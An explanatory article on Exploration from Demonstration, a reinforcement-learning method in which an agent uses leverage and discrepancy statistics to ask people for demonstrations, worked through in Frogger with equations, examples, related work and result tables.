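# Andrea Thomaz and Kaushik Subramanian on exploration from demonstration in reinforcement learning

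## What a demonstration can tell a learning agent

Exploration from Demonstration (EfD) is a method for speeding up reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by acting and receiving rewards. An agent running EfD detects where its model of the task is weak and asks a person to demonstrate how to get there. It uses the demonstration to explore, but still learns its final behavior from the task's reward. Kaushik Subramanian, Charles Isbell and Andrea Thomaz published the method in 2016, in *Exploration from Demonstration for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*.

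Subramanian was then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, advised by Isbell and co-advised by Thomaz, who was by that time at the University of Texas at Austin. EfD later became a chapter of Subramanian's 2020 dissertation, *Policy-Based Exploration for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Subramanian now leads a team at Sony AI working on Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that races in a video game. Isbell became chancellor of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in July 2025. Thomaz co-founded Diligent Robotics, which makes the hospital delivery robot Moxi, and will continue to run it under its new owner, Serve Robotics, according to The Robot Report. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, announced the completed purchase in *Welcoming Diligent Robotics*.

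### Frogger as a learning problem

The main test of EfD uses a version of the arcade game Frogger. A frog starts somewhere in the bottom row of a grid and has to reach the top row. Cars drive left or right along the rows in between, and the top row has pits of water. A *state* is a full description of one moment, made up of the frog's position and each car's position and direction. The frog has five *actions*, which are moving in any of the four directions and staying put. The *reward* is +1000 for reaching the goal, −100 for dying and 0 for every other move. The episode ends when the frog reaches the goal or dies.

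A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy that collects the most long-term reward, discounted for delay. The discount factor γ is 0.99 in the Frogger experiments, so a reward is worth one per cent less for each step the agent has to wait. To compare actions, the agent keeps a *Q-value* for each action in each state, which is its estimate of the long-term reward from taking that action there. If the frog is just below a dry slot in the top row, the true value of hopping up is 1000. If the frog is one row further back and the road is clear, the value is 990.

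Frogger has far too many arrangements of frog and cars for a table of Q-values, so the agent computes them from features. A list of zeros and ones, φ(s), describes the state. The longer list φ(s, a) has one block per action, with φ(s) copied into the block for action a and zeros everywhere else, which in effect gives each action its own set of weights. The Q-value is the weighted sum $Q(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^T\theta$, where θ holds the weights. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, the learning algorithm, Q-learning, makes this correction:

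$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \phi(s',a')^T\theta - \phi(s,a)^T\theta$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta\,\phi(s,a)$$

The quantity δ is the *temporal-difference (TD) error*, the gap between the agent's current Q-value and the estimate implied by the reward and state that followed. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap each update closes. If every weight is still zero when the frog first hops into the top row, δ equals the reward of 1000, because nothing follows the end of an episode. With the paper's learning rate of 0.0006, the weight of each active feature in the "up" block then rises by 0.6. When the frog later visits the row below, the "max" term includes some of that value, and the update passes it one row further down. Value spreads backwards from the goal in this way, but only after the frog has reached the goal at least once.

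The "max" also makes Q-learning *off-policy*, which means the agent can behave in one way while learning the value of behaving in another. This works because the correction assumes that the agent will take the best-looking action next, whatever it actually does. EfD depends on this property. A frog can wander downhill to explore, for example, without learning that going downhill is the way to win. With a table of Q-values, the method provably converges as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. There is no general guarantee with linear features, though Subramanian notes that the method tends to perform well in practice.

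### Why random exploration stalls

An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value never finds out whether its estimates are wrong. It has to explore, meaning that it sometimes acts to gain information. The usual recipe is *epsilon-greedy*: with probability ε pick an action uniformly at random, otherwise take the best-looking one. *Softmax* or Boltzmann exploration favours actions in proportion to how good they look:

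$$\pi_B(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

The 2016 paper omits the exponential from the denominator, apparently by mistake. The temperature τ controls how strongly the rule favours actions with higher Q-values. At the paper's setting of 50, an action with a Q-value of 100 is chosen about 65 per cent of the time if the other four actions have Q-values of zero. When all five Q-values are zero, each action has a one-in-five chance of being chosen.

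That is the agent's situation at the start of Frogger, and a rough calculation shows how bad it is. Suppose there were no cars or water, and the frog chose uniformly among its five actions, staying where it is when it bumps into the bottom edge. Because up and down moves tend to cancel, it would need 5n(n+1)/2 moves on average to climb n rows. Reaching the top row would take 225 moves on the smallest grid in the experiments (10 rows, so n = 9) and 2,805 on the largest (34 rows, so n = 33). With the cars back, any of those moves can kill the frog, and the next frog starts again from the bottom row.

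The agent gets zero reward for reaching any row below the top, so the reward doesn't guide it along the way. Nearly all the first nonzero TD errors come from deaths, and to an agent that has learned only from deaths, never leaving the bottom row looks like a good policy. Some automatic methods explore more cleverly, for instance by counting visits and favouring actions the agent has rarely tried, but Subramanian and colleagues argue that these need too many samples when the state space is large and the goal is far away. A person who knows the game, however, can get the frog up five rows in a few seconds.

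### What the same recording can mean

Suppose someone does that, moving the frog from the bottom row to the fifth, waiting once for a car to pass, and then stops playing. The recording is a sequence of states and actions. How the agent should use it depends on what the agent takes the recording to be.

The oldest view is that a demonstration gives the agent behaviour to copy. Chernova and Thomaz (2014), in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, describe learning from demonstration as deriving a policy from a teacher's examples, in the hope that it generalises to states the teacher never visited. The agent treats the teacher's action in each state as the correct one. But the recording covers few states, and the agent copies the teacher's mistakes too. A frog that learned from this recording would climb to the fifth row without having learned what to do there. Taylor, Suay and Chernova (2011),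 in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Human Demonstrations of Varying Ability*, note more generally that pure copying limits the agent to roughly the teacher's level.

The recording could instead be evidence of what the person wants. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour, and the agent then works out its own policy for that reward. In one Bayesian version that Chernova and Thomaz describe, the agent starts with a prior over possible tasks and uses the demonstration to update it. This is attractive when nobody can write the reward down, and researchers have used it to teach a helicopter to fly. In Frogger the reward is already known, and the inference would go wrong anyway, because the natural conclusion from our recording is that the person likes the fifth row.

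A third use keeps the known reward and treats the demonstration as a starting policy to improve on. Taylor and colleagues tried this in simulated robot soccer, where three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. A person played 20 episodes, which took less than three minutes, and a rule learner reduced the recording to four if-then rules. In the variant they came to prefer, the agents followed those rules at first, then gradually relied more on what they learned from reward. Agents with the rules needed 7.9 hours of simulated play to reach an average of 14 seconds of possession, compared with 13.5 hours for agents without a demonstration. All the agents ended up better than the teacher, even those without a demonstration, so the demonstration mostly saved training time.

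Poor demonstrations did surprisingly little harm. Taylor and colleagues ran the game at about five times normal speed so that one of their teachers could hardly keep up. That teacher's average possession fell from 10.5 seconds to 4.3. Agents that started from this poor play learned more slowly than agents that started from the same person's normal play, but they finished at about the same level.

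### Demonstrations as reusable sub-tasks

Crossing a road is useful in every game of Frogger, wherever the frog is going next. The recording could teach the agent a skill that it stores and uses as if it were a single action. Reinforcement learning formalizes such a skill as an *option*, which consists of a policy, a set of states where the agent may start it, and a rule for when it ends. Designing options by hand is slow, and programs that search for them tend to produce redundant ones.

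Five years before EfD, the same three researchers studied whether ordinary people could supply options. For *Learning Options through Human Interaction* (2011), Subramanian, Isbell and Thomaz had ten volunteers each play either Pac-Man or Taxi, in which a cab on a 5×5 grid fetches and delivers a passenger. The volunteers played with buttons for the basic moves, then proposed new buttons that would make winning "easier and faster". Everyone assigned to Pac-Man asked for "go to the closest food", "avoid ghost" and "go to the nearest power pellet". In Taxi, 60 per cent asked for "go to passenger and pickup", and the same share asked for the equivalent at the destination.

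Six of the volunteers then taught the most popular buttons. For each button, they answered yes-or-no questions about which features of the game mattered and played out examples from random starting points. The program used these to learn three decision trees, one for each part of the option. Accuracy became acceptable after about 40 examples, and teaching took at most 15 minutes on average in Taxi and 20 in Pac-Man. The researchers compared planning with these options to planning with basic moves alone and to planning with options from an automatic method that searches for bottleneck states, which many successful routes pass through.

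| Game | What the planner could use | Computation time (seconds) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Basic moves | 17.45 | −2.294 |
| Taxi | Human options | 10.45 | −4.294 |
| Taxi | Automatic options | 25.75 | −4.311 |
| Pac-Man | Basic moves | 600 | 1890 |
| Pac-Man | Human options | 60.45 | 1790 |
| Pac-Man | Automatic options | 120.47 | 1442 |

The human options made planning ten times faster in Pac-Man, with a loss of about five per cent of the reward. The trade-off was worse in Taxi, and the human options' advantage in reward over the automatic ones was too small to mean much. The automatic method produced nine options in Taxi, with a separate one for each pickup point and each destination, while people used two general ones. The researchers also noticed that options rarely ran to completion in Pac-Man, because an agent on its way to food has to abandon the plan when a ghost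 appears, and "avoid ghost" has no natural end.

Later work in the group treated such rules as a separate category, *constraints*, which mark actions to avoid. In *Discovery, Evaluation, and Exploration of Human Supplied Options and Constraints*, Rosalia, Tokadlı and colleagues (2015) collected options and constraints from Pac-Man players. One rule from the better players was to clear a quarter of the board of food before leaving it. Always obeying this rule hurt the agent's performance, but an agent that sometimes broke it scored higher than one without the rule. This suggests that the players were describing a habit with exceptions they had not thought to mention.

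In the sixth chapter of the dissertation, Subramanian puts options and constraints to work together in Monte Carlo tree search. A tree-search planner does not learn a policy for the whole game. Before each move it simulates many possible futures from the current state and picks the action whose futures look best. The cost grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks, and the largest Pac-Man maps called for looking about 350 steps ahead. The planner had two options (eat food, eat a power capsule) and one constraint (avoid the nearest ghost), all learned from human play. While an option was running, it drew each simulated action with probability

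$$P(a \mid s) \propto P_{\text{option}}(a \mid s)\; P_{\text{constraint}}(a \mid s)^{\beta}$$

where β sets how much to trust the constraint. Options carry the search further ahead, because one choice now covers many steps. Where the search stops, the constraint plays on alone for a while, as a check on whether Pac-Man could survive from there. On a small map with a trap, plain search went for the nearest food, ran into a dead end and finished on −495 points. Search with the constraint took the long way round and finished on 497.

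Subramanian then ran four versions of the planner on maps of increasing size. The version with neither options nor the constraint, which used only basic moves, did worst. Adding only options increased the reward it collected, but it died in four of five trials on the largest map. With only the constraint, it stayed alive longer and ate everything nearby, then wandered because the remaining food was beyond its horizon. Only the planner with both could reliably beat the largest map. The averages come from five trials, and the ghosts in this experiment moved at random, which presumably makes them easier to escape than ghosts that chase the player. Still, options and the constraint failed in very different ways when used alone, which helps explain why combining them works better.

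### A route to somewhere the agent does not know

EfD requires much less than any of this. The agent selects two states, one where its model is good and one where it is poor, and the game's interface highlights both. The person plays from the first to the second, or declines. Supervised learning turns the recording into a policy, much as in copying, but the agent uses that policy only when it explores. Because Q-learning is off-policy, the updates to the Q-values do not depend on whether the person played well.

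Under this reading, our half-finished recording is adequate. It gets the frog to the fifth row more often than chance would, and the agent can learn from the reward what to do from there. The person giving the demonstration needs to know how the frog and the cars move, but doesn't need a plan for winning. Some of the agent's requests would even be harmful under the other readings. Subramanian and colleagues report that the agent occasionally asks for a route from a state near the goal to one further away. An agent that copied this route would learn to retreat, whereas one that uses it to explore gets a better estimate of what the states further from the goal are worth.

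The 2016 paper overstates, though, when it says that all the earlier methods it reviews require or assume optimal information from the human. It cites among them the robot-soccer study by Taylor and colleagues, in which deliberately handicapped teachers still helped. Those teachers were trying to play the game, however badly, and they chose what to show. In EfD, the agent instead chooses where a demonstration starts and ends, using two statistics from linear regression, leverage and discrepancy, to find where its model is weak.

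## How the agent decides where it needs a demonstration

Linear regression fits a weighted sum of features to a set of observations, and statisticians have standard formulas for finding the observations that most influence the fit. Subramanian and colleagues borrow two of these formulas because Q-learning with linear features resembles a least-squares regression. They reason that an agent should learn faster if it seeks out the most influential observations, which are those that are unlike the rest or that the model predicts badly.

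Q-learning can be written in the usual regression form, $X\beta = y$, with the weights θ in place of β. Each move the agent makes adds a row to X containing the features φ(s, a) of the state and action. The matching entry in y is the target of the update, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The TD error is the residual, the difference between the target and the fitted value.

Treating Q-learning as a regression works well for the inputs, X, and less well for the targets, y. The targets in an ordinary regression are fixed, but the agent computes its targets from its own weights, so they change whenever it learns. Regression also solves directly for the best-fitting weights, while Q-learning only adjusts them slightly after each move. These differences don't affect a statistic that depends on X alone, but one that uses the residuals becomes an approximation.

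The claim about influence is also somewhat imprecise. How much one observation changes a fitted regression depends on its novelty and its error together, so a very unusual point that lies exactly on the fitted line changes nothing. EfD's agent nevertheless asks for a demonstration when either statistic is high. Regression theory doesn't justify this rule, but it seems reasonable for exploration, where an unfamiliar place is worth investigating even if the first visit held no surprise. Subramanian and colleagues offer faster learning as a hypothesis, and it can hold only where more data would reduce the error.

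### Leverage

Leverage measures how unlike the other observations a given observation is. It depends only on the features and ignores rewards. The formula starts from the *hat matrix*:

$$H = X(X^TX)^{-1}X^T$$

H is called the hat matrix because multiplying the measurements y by it gives the fitted values ŷ. The leverage of observation i is the diagonal entry $h_{ii}$, which lies between 0 and 1 and gives the weight of that observation's measurement in its own fitted value. A leverage near 1 means that the other observations contribute almost nothing to the fit at that point. The agent treats any point with a leverage above 0.5 as novel.

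If every state-action pair has its own feature, which is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, a pair's leverage is about 1 divided by its number of visits: 1 after the first visit, 0.5 after the second and 0.1 after the tenth. Only the first visit passes the threshold. Leverage is more useful than a visit count when states share features, as they do in Frogger. An arrangement of frog and cars that is new to the agent may still have low leverage, because the agent has often seen the frog in that square and the cars in those places separately.

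Storing every move would take too much memory, so the agent keeps only the matrix $A^{-1}$, where $A = X^TX$. When a new row x arrives, the Sherman-Morrison formula updates the inverse directly:

$$(A + x^Tx)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}x^Tx\,A^{-1}}{1 + xA^{-1}x^T}$$

The leverage of x is then $xA^{-1}x^T$. At the start, $A^{-1}$ is the identity matrix multiplied by 10,000, which represents almost complete ignorance. EfD updates the matrix before it computes the leverage, so in the one-feature-per-pair example, a new pair has a leverage of just under 1. Without the update, it would be 10,000.

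### Discrepancy

A frog could cross the same square a hundred times and still predict badly what happens there. Discrepancy is meant to catch this. It is the TD error divided by an estimate of how large the errors usually are, and statisticians call it the *externally studentized residual*. "Externally" means that the estimate leaves out the observation in question, so that one huge error cannot hide by inflating the average. For observation i with TD error $e_i$,

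$$t_i = \frac{e_i}{\sqrt{MSE_{(i)}(1-h_{ii})}}, \qquad MSE_{(i)} = \frac{(n-p)\,MSE - \dfrac{e_i^2}{1-h_{ii}}}{n-p-1}$$

where n is the number of observations, p the number of features and MSE the mean squared error. The agent flags the observation if $t_i$ is above 2 or below −2.

In an invented case with n = 100, p = 10 and an MSE of 4, a typical error is about 2, and the agent makes a move with a TD error of 5 and a leverage of 0.1. Leaving that move out gives an MSE of (90 × 4 − 25/0.9)/89, or about 3.73, so the discrepancy is 5/√(3.73 × 0.9), or about 2.7. The agent asks for a demonstration, although leverage alone would not have prompted one. If the error were 3 at the same leverage, the discrepancy would be about 1.6 and the agent would not ask.

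The agent can update $A^{-1}$ one move at a time, but not the MSE, because the "max" in the targets changes the errors of old observations whenever the weights change. Instead, it keeps a sliding window of recent moves and recomputes the MSE over them. Subramanian and colleagues do not give the window's length.

The threshold of 2 is loose. If errors followed a normal distribution, about one observation in twenty would exceed it by chance, and an agent makes thousands of moves. In a later chapter of the dissertation, Subramanian gives 3 as the usual cut-off. The exact choice apparently matters little in Frogger, where thresholds from 2 to 6 all worked well.

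### From a flagged state to a request

The flagged state becomes the target of the demonstration. The agent has just visited this state, but it probably got there by luck and needs to return several times to learn anything.

To choose the starting point, the agent computes the leverage of each observation in the current episode and picks the state whose leverage is closest to the mean. Subramanian and colleagues describe this as finding a state the agent knows well, but the state nearest the mean is not usually the most familiar one. Suppose the leverages in an episode are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60. The mean is 0.16, so the agent picks the state at 0.10 and passes over three with lower leverage, which it knows better. This may be useful by accident, because if unfamiliarity grows as the frog moves up the board, the rule favours starting points near the edge of what the agent knows,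 which keeps the demonstrations short.

The person can decline a single request or stop taking requests altogether. In Frogger, the person often can't reach the exact target, because the cars will have moved by the time the frog arrives. The method tolerates this, and the agent asks again if the target still has high leverage or discrepancy on a later visit.

Without a limit, the agent would ask for demonstrations constantly, since flagged states tend to lie close together. After each request, it therefore plays alone for 500 steps on the 10-row board, 2,000 on the 18-row board and 5,000 on the 34-row board. It keeps learning and updating leverage during this time but makes no requests.

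### What the statistics pick out

Subramanian and colleagues first checked the two statistics on an 18×18 grid, without any demonstrations. The agent starts in a random square and has to reach the top right corner, with a reward of −1 for each step. Some squares are "isolated", meaning that an attempt to enter them from an ordinary square succeeds only one time in ten. Others are "slippery", and leaving one gives a random reward between −12 and +10.

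After an agent had moved at random for 50 episodes, the isolated squares stood out on its leverage map, with values of 0.5 or more. Each square has its own feature, so the map shows where the agent had hardly tried some action. In another 50 episodes, the agent ran Q-learning while still moving at random. The slippery squares then had discrepancies above 2, as did the area around the goal, where the agent's estimates were still poor. The researchers had designed the isolated squares to be hard to reach and the slippery ones to be hard to predict, so the maps confirm that the formulas work as intended, but not that going to these places helps an agent learn.

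The requests in Frogger are more informative. The agent first asked for routes to rows near the bottom of the board, and later for routes to rows further up. On the 18-row board, leverage prompted one request for a route between two positions about four rows apart. Discrepancy prompted another for a route ending at a car, where the frog dies and the agent receives −100. The agent had failed to predict that outcome, so it asked the person to demonstrate it. It also requested routes that led away from the goal, and some that started and ended on the same square, with only the cars having moved. A person who thought the aim was to win might reasonably refuse many of these requests.

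### Where the statistics mislead

The slippery squares expose a problem with discrepancy, because their reward is random and the error there cannot fall below a certain point. The reward averages −1, the same as an ordinary step, so the squares make no difference to the best route. Subramanian and colleagues write that discrepancy would draw the agent there until it had modelled the squares and the error decreased, but even an agent that knew the average perfectly would typically be off by about 6.4.

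This problem gets worse as the agent improves elsewhere, because discrepancy measures an error relative to the agent's overall error. Suppose that one move in ten leaves a slippery square and the agent predicts all the others perfectly. The mean squared error is then about 4, and a typical error on a slippery square gives a discrepancy of about 3. The agent would keep asking for routes to a square where it has nothing left to learn. Leverage does not have this problem, because repeated visits to a square always lower its leverage.

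This was unlikely to show up in Frogger, because the game's moves and rewards are deterministic within an episode, and Subramanian and colleagues report that the agent eventually stopped asking for demonstrations. The dissertation acknowledges that EfD is poorly suited to highly stochastic tasks and to tasks with many actions, but the reason it gives is the amount of computation required. It also describes a pole-balancing agent, running a later variant without a human teacher, that fell over repeatedly because discrepancy rewarded it for falling until it could predict the fall.

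Another limitation is that the agent can ask only about states it has reached. If the frog has never got past row six, the agent can't ask about row seven. This matters less in Frogger because the frog can advance gradually, with each demonstration taking it to the edge of the area it knows and a few exploratory moves taking it further. It would matter more in a task where reaching the important region requires a long sequence of moves that the agent never finds by chance. Subramanian and colleagues suggest having the agent learn a model of the task, so that it could ask about states it has not visited.

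Both formulas also assume fixed features and a linear model. A deep neural network changes its features as it learns, so old entries in $A^{-1}$ go out of date. Subramanian suggests treating the network's last layer as the linear model, but calls this the trivial solution and leaves a better one to future work. The size of $A^{-1}$ is also a difficulty. Even the small gridworld has 1,296 features, one for each pair of square and action, which gives the matrix about 1.7 million entries.

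### Other ways of deciding when to ask

The best-known earlier method, DAgger, is meant for learners that copy an expert and fail once a small mistake takes them outside the recorded states. It lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in the states it reaches and retrains on the enlarged set of examples. Subramanian and colleagues describe it as collecting examples after mistakes, but according to *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018), the expert has to supply an action at every step. On either account, DAgger needs an expert good enough to copy. It targets states where the copy would go wrong, whereas EfD targets states where the agent's estimates of long-term reward are weak. Some of DAgger's successors request help more selectively. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), ThriftyDAgger uses novelty and risk to decide when to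 bring in the human.

Chen and colleagues extended asking for demonstrations to deep Q-learning. One version of their agent has ten output heads that each estimate the Q-values, and it measures how much the heads disagree. The other adds learned noise to the last layer and computes the variance of the Q-value, which is $\phi(s)^T\Sigma\,\phi(s)$ plus a constant. The first term has the same form as leverage, with a learned matrix $\Sigma$ in place of $A^{-1}$. They also dropped fixed thresholds because the typical level of uncertainty changes during training. Their agent asks when its uncertainty is high compared with recent steps, and the expert then takes over for up to five actions.

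They compared an agent that asked an expert for help when uncertain with one that asked the same expert at random moments, a comparison the EfD paper lacks. The agent that asked when uncertain solved the task in fewer steps in seven of eight comparisons. On a task called Acrobot, the median fell from 55,000 steps to 8,000. The experts were partly trained networks, so the results are weak evidence about human teachers, but they are better evidence than anything in the EfD paper that it matters when the agent asks.

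Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2024) went back to the TD error in *Give Me an Example Like This*. Their method, EARLY, averages the size of the error over a whole episode. If the average is among the highest of recent episodes, the agent requests a complete demonstration from the starting point of the most uncertain one. In *Robot Policy Transfer with Online Demonstrations*, Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) used the same rule to adapt trained robot-arm policies to new objects, tasks and arms, comparing each episode with the previous 20. This approach beat methods that received their demonstrations in advance. Random rewards would presumably make the rule unreliable, as they do with discrepancy. Some episode will also always rank near the top, so only a fixed limit on demonstrations guarantees that the requests end.

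Work from 2026 mostly concerns large pretrained robot models that learn by imitation, without a reward. In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) used a separate predictor to estimate from the model's output probabilities whether the model needs help. Each demonstration they collected ran from the first uncertain state in an attempt to the end of the task. Success across ten simulated tasks rose from 59.8 to 72.4 per cent, while the same number of demonstrations from the tasks' normal starting points gave 60.2 per cent. Training on the new demonstrations alone cut success to 28.4 per cent, because the model forgot much of what it could already do. *VR-DAgger* (2026) estimates uncertainty by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and shows a person only the most uncertain moments of failed attempts.

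In most of these methods, the demonstration starts where the learner is uncertain and shows what to do next. In EfD, the demonstration ends there and shows the agent how to reach that point, because the agent needs a way to gather more experience rather than the right action to imitate.

Newer work also addresses the slippery-square problem more directly. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) separates uncertainty due to missing data, which shrinks with relevant demonstrations, from ambiguity that no demonstration can remove. Only the first is a good reason to ask for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) train the decision to ask on how useful past interventions were. A robot trained this way could in principle learn that help is useless in some places, even when it is uncertain there.

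### What the teacher gets to see

Thomaz had argued for years that machine learners should use the way people naturally teach. A good teacher keeps track of what the learner does and doesn't understand, and a good learner makes this easy to see. Six years before EfD, Thomaz and Isbell tested part of this idea with Zang and Tian. For *Batch versus Interactive Learning by Demonstration* (2010), they asked 20 people to teach an agent a small version of Pac-Man with nine dots and one ghost.

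Half of the teachers played 30 games as demonstrations, and the agent then practised alone for 60 games. The others played 15 games, after which the agent practised out of sight for 30. They then watched it play another 45 games and could pause, rewind and show it what it should have done, up to 15 times. The agents that received live feedback ended up playing better, although their teachers gave only 24 demonstrations on average. All ten of these teachers could estimate how well their agent played, but only half of the others could. Seven of the ten said they had changed their teaching strategy, and the teachers whose agents started out worst changed it most.

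The evidence for a difference in the agents' scores is weaker than the evidence for differences in what the teachers knew. The score difference was significant at only some points late in training, and the reported p-values are one-sided. The teachers who watched could also start a demonstration in the middle of a game, which may have helped whatever they had learned about the agent. Still, the results fit Thomaz's view that people teach better when they can see what the learner needs.

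In that study the agent could not make requests, so the teachers had to work out its weaknesses by watching. EfD identifies those weaknesses for them, but shows them only two highlighted states and not the reason for the request. Hou and Eiben (2025), in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, found that such requests can be hard to interpret. They had 26 people teach a simulated robot arm to push a cube past an obstacle. Of those who received EARLY's requests, only one in thirteen (7.7 per cent) realised that the robot was asking about situations where it lacked confidence.

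The remaining teachers received requests that began near the goal and gradually became harder. Most of them recognised the pattern. While giving ten successful demonstrations, they had a median of 5 failed attempts, compared with 11 in the EARLY group. When the teachers later chose the starting positions themselves, robots taught by this group reached a median success rate of 90 per cent, compared with zero in the EARLY group. EfD's requests in Frogger also moved gradually up the board from the bottom, which may have made them easier to follow. But the two human teachers already knew the game, and Subramanian and colleagues do not report what the teachers thought of the requests.

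## How demonstrations and reward are combined, and how well it worked

After a person plays a requested route, the agent uses logistic regression to train a policy on the recording, so that the policy is likely to choose the person's moves in similar states. An agent that always followed this policy would keep heading for unfamiliar states and might never pursue the goal. Subramanian and colleagues therefore combine the policy with two other signals, and the agent uses the combination only when exploring.

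### The exploration policy

Subramanian and colleagues define the exploration policy as

$$\pi_E(a \mid s) \propto \big(\pi_O(a \mid s) + \pi_L(a \mid s)\big)\,\pi_B(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_O$ is the policy learned from demonstrations, $\pi_L$ is the leverage of each action (its novelty) and $\pi_B$ is the softmax of the Q-values. The agent works out the product for each action and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Here is an invented case with four actions:

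| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration policy | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Leverage | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Softmax of Q-values | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (Demonstration + leverage) × softmax | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Exploration policy | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Because of the addition, an action can become likely either because the teacher took it or because the agent has hardly tried it. Action 3 gets 22 per cent because the agent has hardly tried it, although its Q-value is the lowest of the four.

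The multiplication, which also appears in the group's earlier work on policy shaping, lets the Q-values rule out actions that look disastrous. If a safe hop has a Q-value of 900 and a hop into a car has −100, the softmax at the paper's temperature of 50 favours the safe hop by nearly 500 million to one, and no demonstration can outweigh that. The softmax does much less to prevent a harmless detour. A hop backwards sets the frog back two moves, so if hopping forward is worth 900, hopping back is worth about 882. The softmax then favours going forward by only 1.4 to one, which a demonstration that leads away from the goal easily outweighs. At this temperature the softmax mainly stops the frog from dying, although Subramanian and colleagues write that it "ensures" the agent picks actions more likely to lead to the goal.

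Adding leverage also makes the agent follow the teacher most closely in familiar states and respond more to novelty elsewhere, an effect they do not discuss. This happens because the demonstration probabilities always sum to one, while the sum of the leverages varies. In a completely new state, all four leverages could be near 1, and the probability of action 1 in the example would fall to 40 per cent. In a state where the agent has tried every action many times, the leverages would be near zero, and the probability would rise to 75 per cent. This suits demonstrations that run from familiar places to unfamiliar ones.

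The agent draws an action from this mixture with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. In Frogger, ε starts at 0.8 and shrinks with each episode:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{0.8\,N_0}{N_0 + \text{episode number}}$$

$N_0$ is 1,500, 2,500 or 5,000, depending on the size of the board. In the example, action 2 has the highest Q-value and action 1 is the teacher's choice. At the start of training, the agent would take action 1 about 42 per cent of the time and action 2 about 34 per cent. After 1,500 episodes on the smallest board, ε is 0.4. With the same table, the agent would then take action 1 in 21 per cent of cases and action 2 in 67 per cent.

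### The algorithm, step by step

For every move, the agent does the following:

1. It computes the exploration policy for the current state, then explores with probability ε or takes the best-looking action.
2. It observes the reward and the next state, and stores the move.
3. It updates the Q-learning weights θ and the matrix $A^{-1}$ that it needs for leverage.
4. It computes leverage and discrepancy. If neither passes its threshold, the agent goes on to the next move.
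5. If one does, the agent picks a starting state from the current episode and asks for a route. It then updates θ and $A^{-1}$ again and plays alone for a fixed number of steps before it can make another request.

At the end of each episode, the agent lowers ε.

The second update of θ, in step 5, suggests that the agent also applies Q-learning to the demonstrated moves and their rewards, though Subramanian and colleagues don't explain this step. If the agent does this, a demonstration helps both by supplying experience directly and by guiding later exploration, and the experiments don't separate these effects.

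More demonstrations are not always better. When the thresholds are low, the agent requests demonstrations so often that the policy it learns from them chooses actions almost at random, presumably because the demonstrated routes lead in many different directions.

### What the reward still decides

The target of every Q-learning update contains the task's reward and the agent's own estimates, with no term for agreement with the teacher. A demonstrator can therefore change where the agent goes but can't correct a wrong reward. If a programmer mistakenly gave +1000 for falling into the water, and a person repeatedly showed the frog the way to a dry slot, the frog would still learn to fall in and would use what it learned from the demonstrations to reach the water sooner.

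Subramanian and colleagues also write that EfD "does not modify any theoretical guarantees", because Q-learning is off-policy. This is reasonable for a table of Q-values, since the mixture gives every action a nonzero probability. But the Frogger agent uses linear features, and they acknowledge in the same paper that Q-learning has no general guarantee with such features.

Exploration can affect what such an agent learns as well as how fast it learns. States share weights, so a frog that spends much of its time around the fifth row will fit the weights to that row, possibly at the expense of others. Even in the tabular case, a guarantee of eventual convergence would not ensure that the agent learns quickly, and EfD is meant to speed up learning.

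### Results in Frogger

The researchers tested EfD on boards of 10, 18 and 34 rows and averaged the results over ten trials. Two people who knew the game supplied between 5 and 30 demonstrations, depending on the board, which took at most 15 minutes in total. There were five baselines:

- uniform random exploration (epsilon-greedy)
- softmax exploration
- exploration by TD error, in which a second Q-function treats the size of the error as a reward
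- exploration by leverage alone
- a policy learned from demonstrations of optimal play, which then served as the starting point for reinforcement learning

EfD reached the optimal policy sooner than all the methods it was compared with, with either teacher. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the TD-error and leverage methods to redundant exploration. The agent that started from optimal demonstrations fell behind on the larger boards, where people could not play optimally from start to goal and their demonstrations covered only a small part of the game.

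The researchers published learning curves for the human teachers. They reported exact episode counts for a simulated oracle, a program that takes the shortest path between the two requested states. To imitate imperfect teachers, they replaced a share of the oracle's moves with random ones. The table shows how many episodes the agent needed to reach the optimal policy.

| Teacher | 10 rows (5 demonstrations) | 18 rows (12 demonstrations) | 34 rows (23 demonstrations) |
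|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | 2,560 ± 150 | 3,194 ± 230 | 4,430 ± 410 |
| 10% random moves | 2,752 ± 321 | 3,470 ± 527 | 4,893 ± 564 |
| 30% random moves | 2,648 ± 469 | 3,304 ± 699 | 5,218 ± 866 |
| 50% random moves | 5,102 ± 932 | 6,329 ± 875 | 7,688 ± 1,043 |
| None (epsilon-greedy) | 6,570 ± 120 | 8,555 ± 212 | 10,000 ± 405 |

These counts must refer to the policy the agent would follow without exploring, because ε was still about 0.42 when the agent with a perfect oracle reached 4,430 episodes on the largest board.

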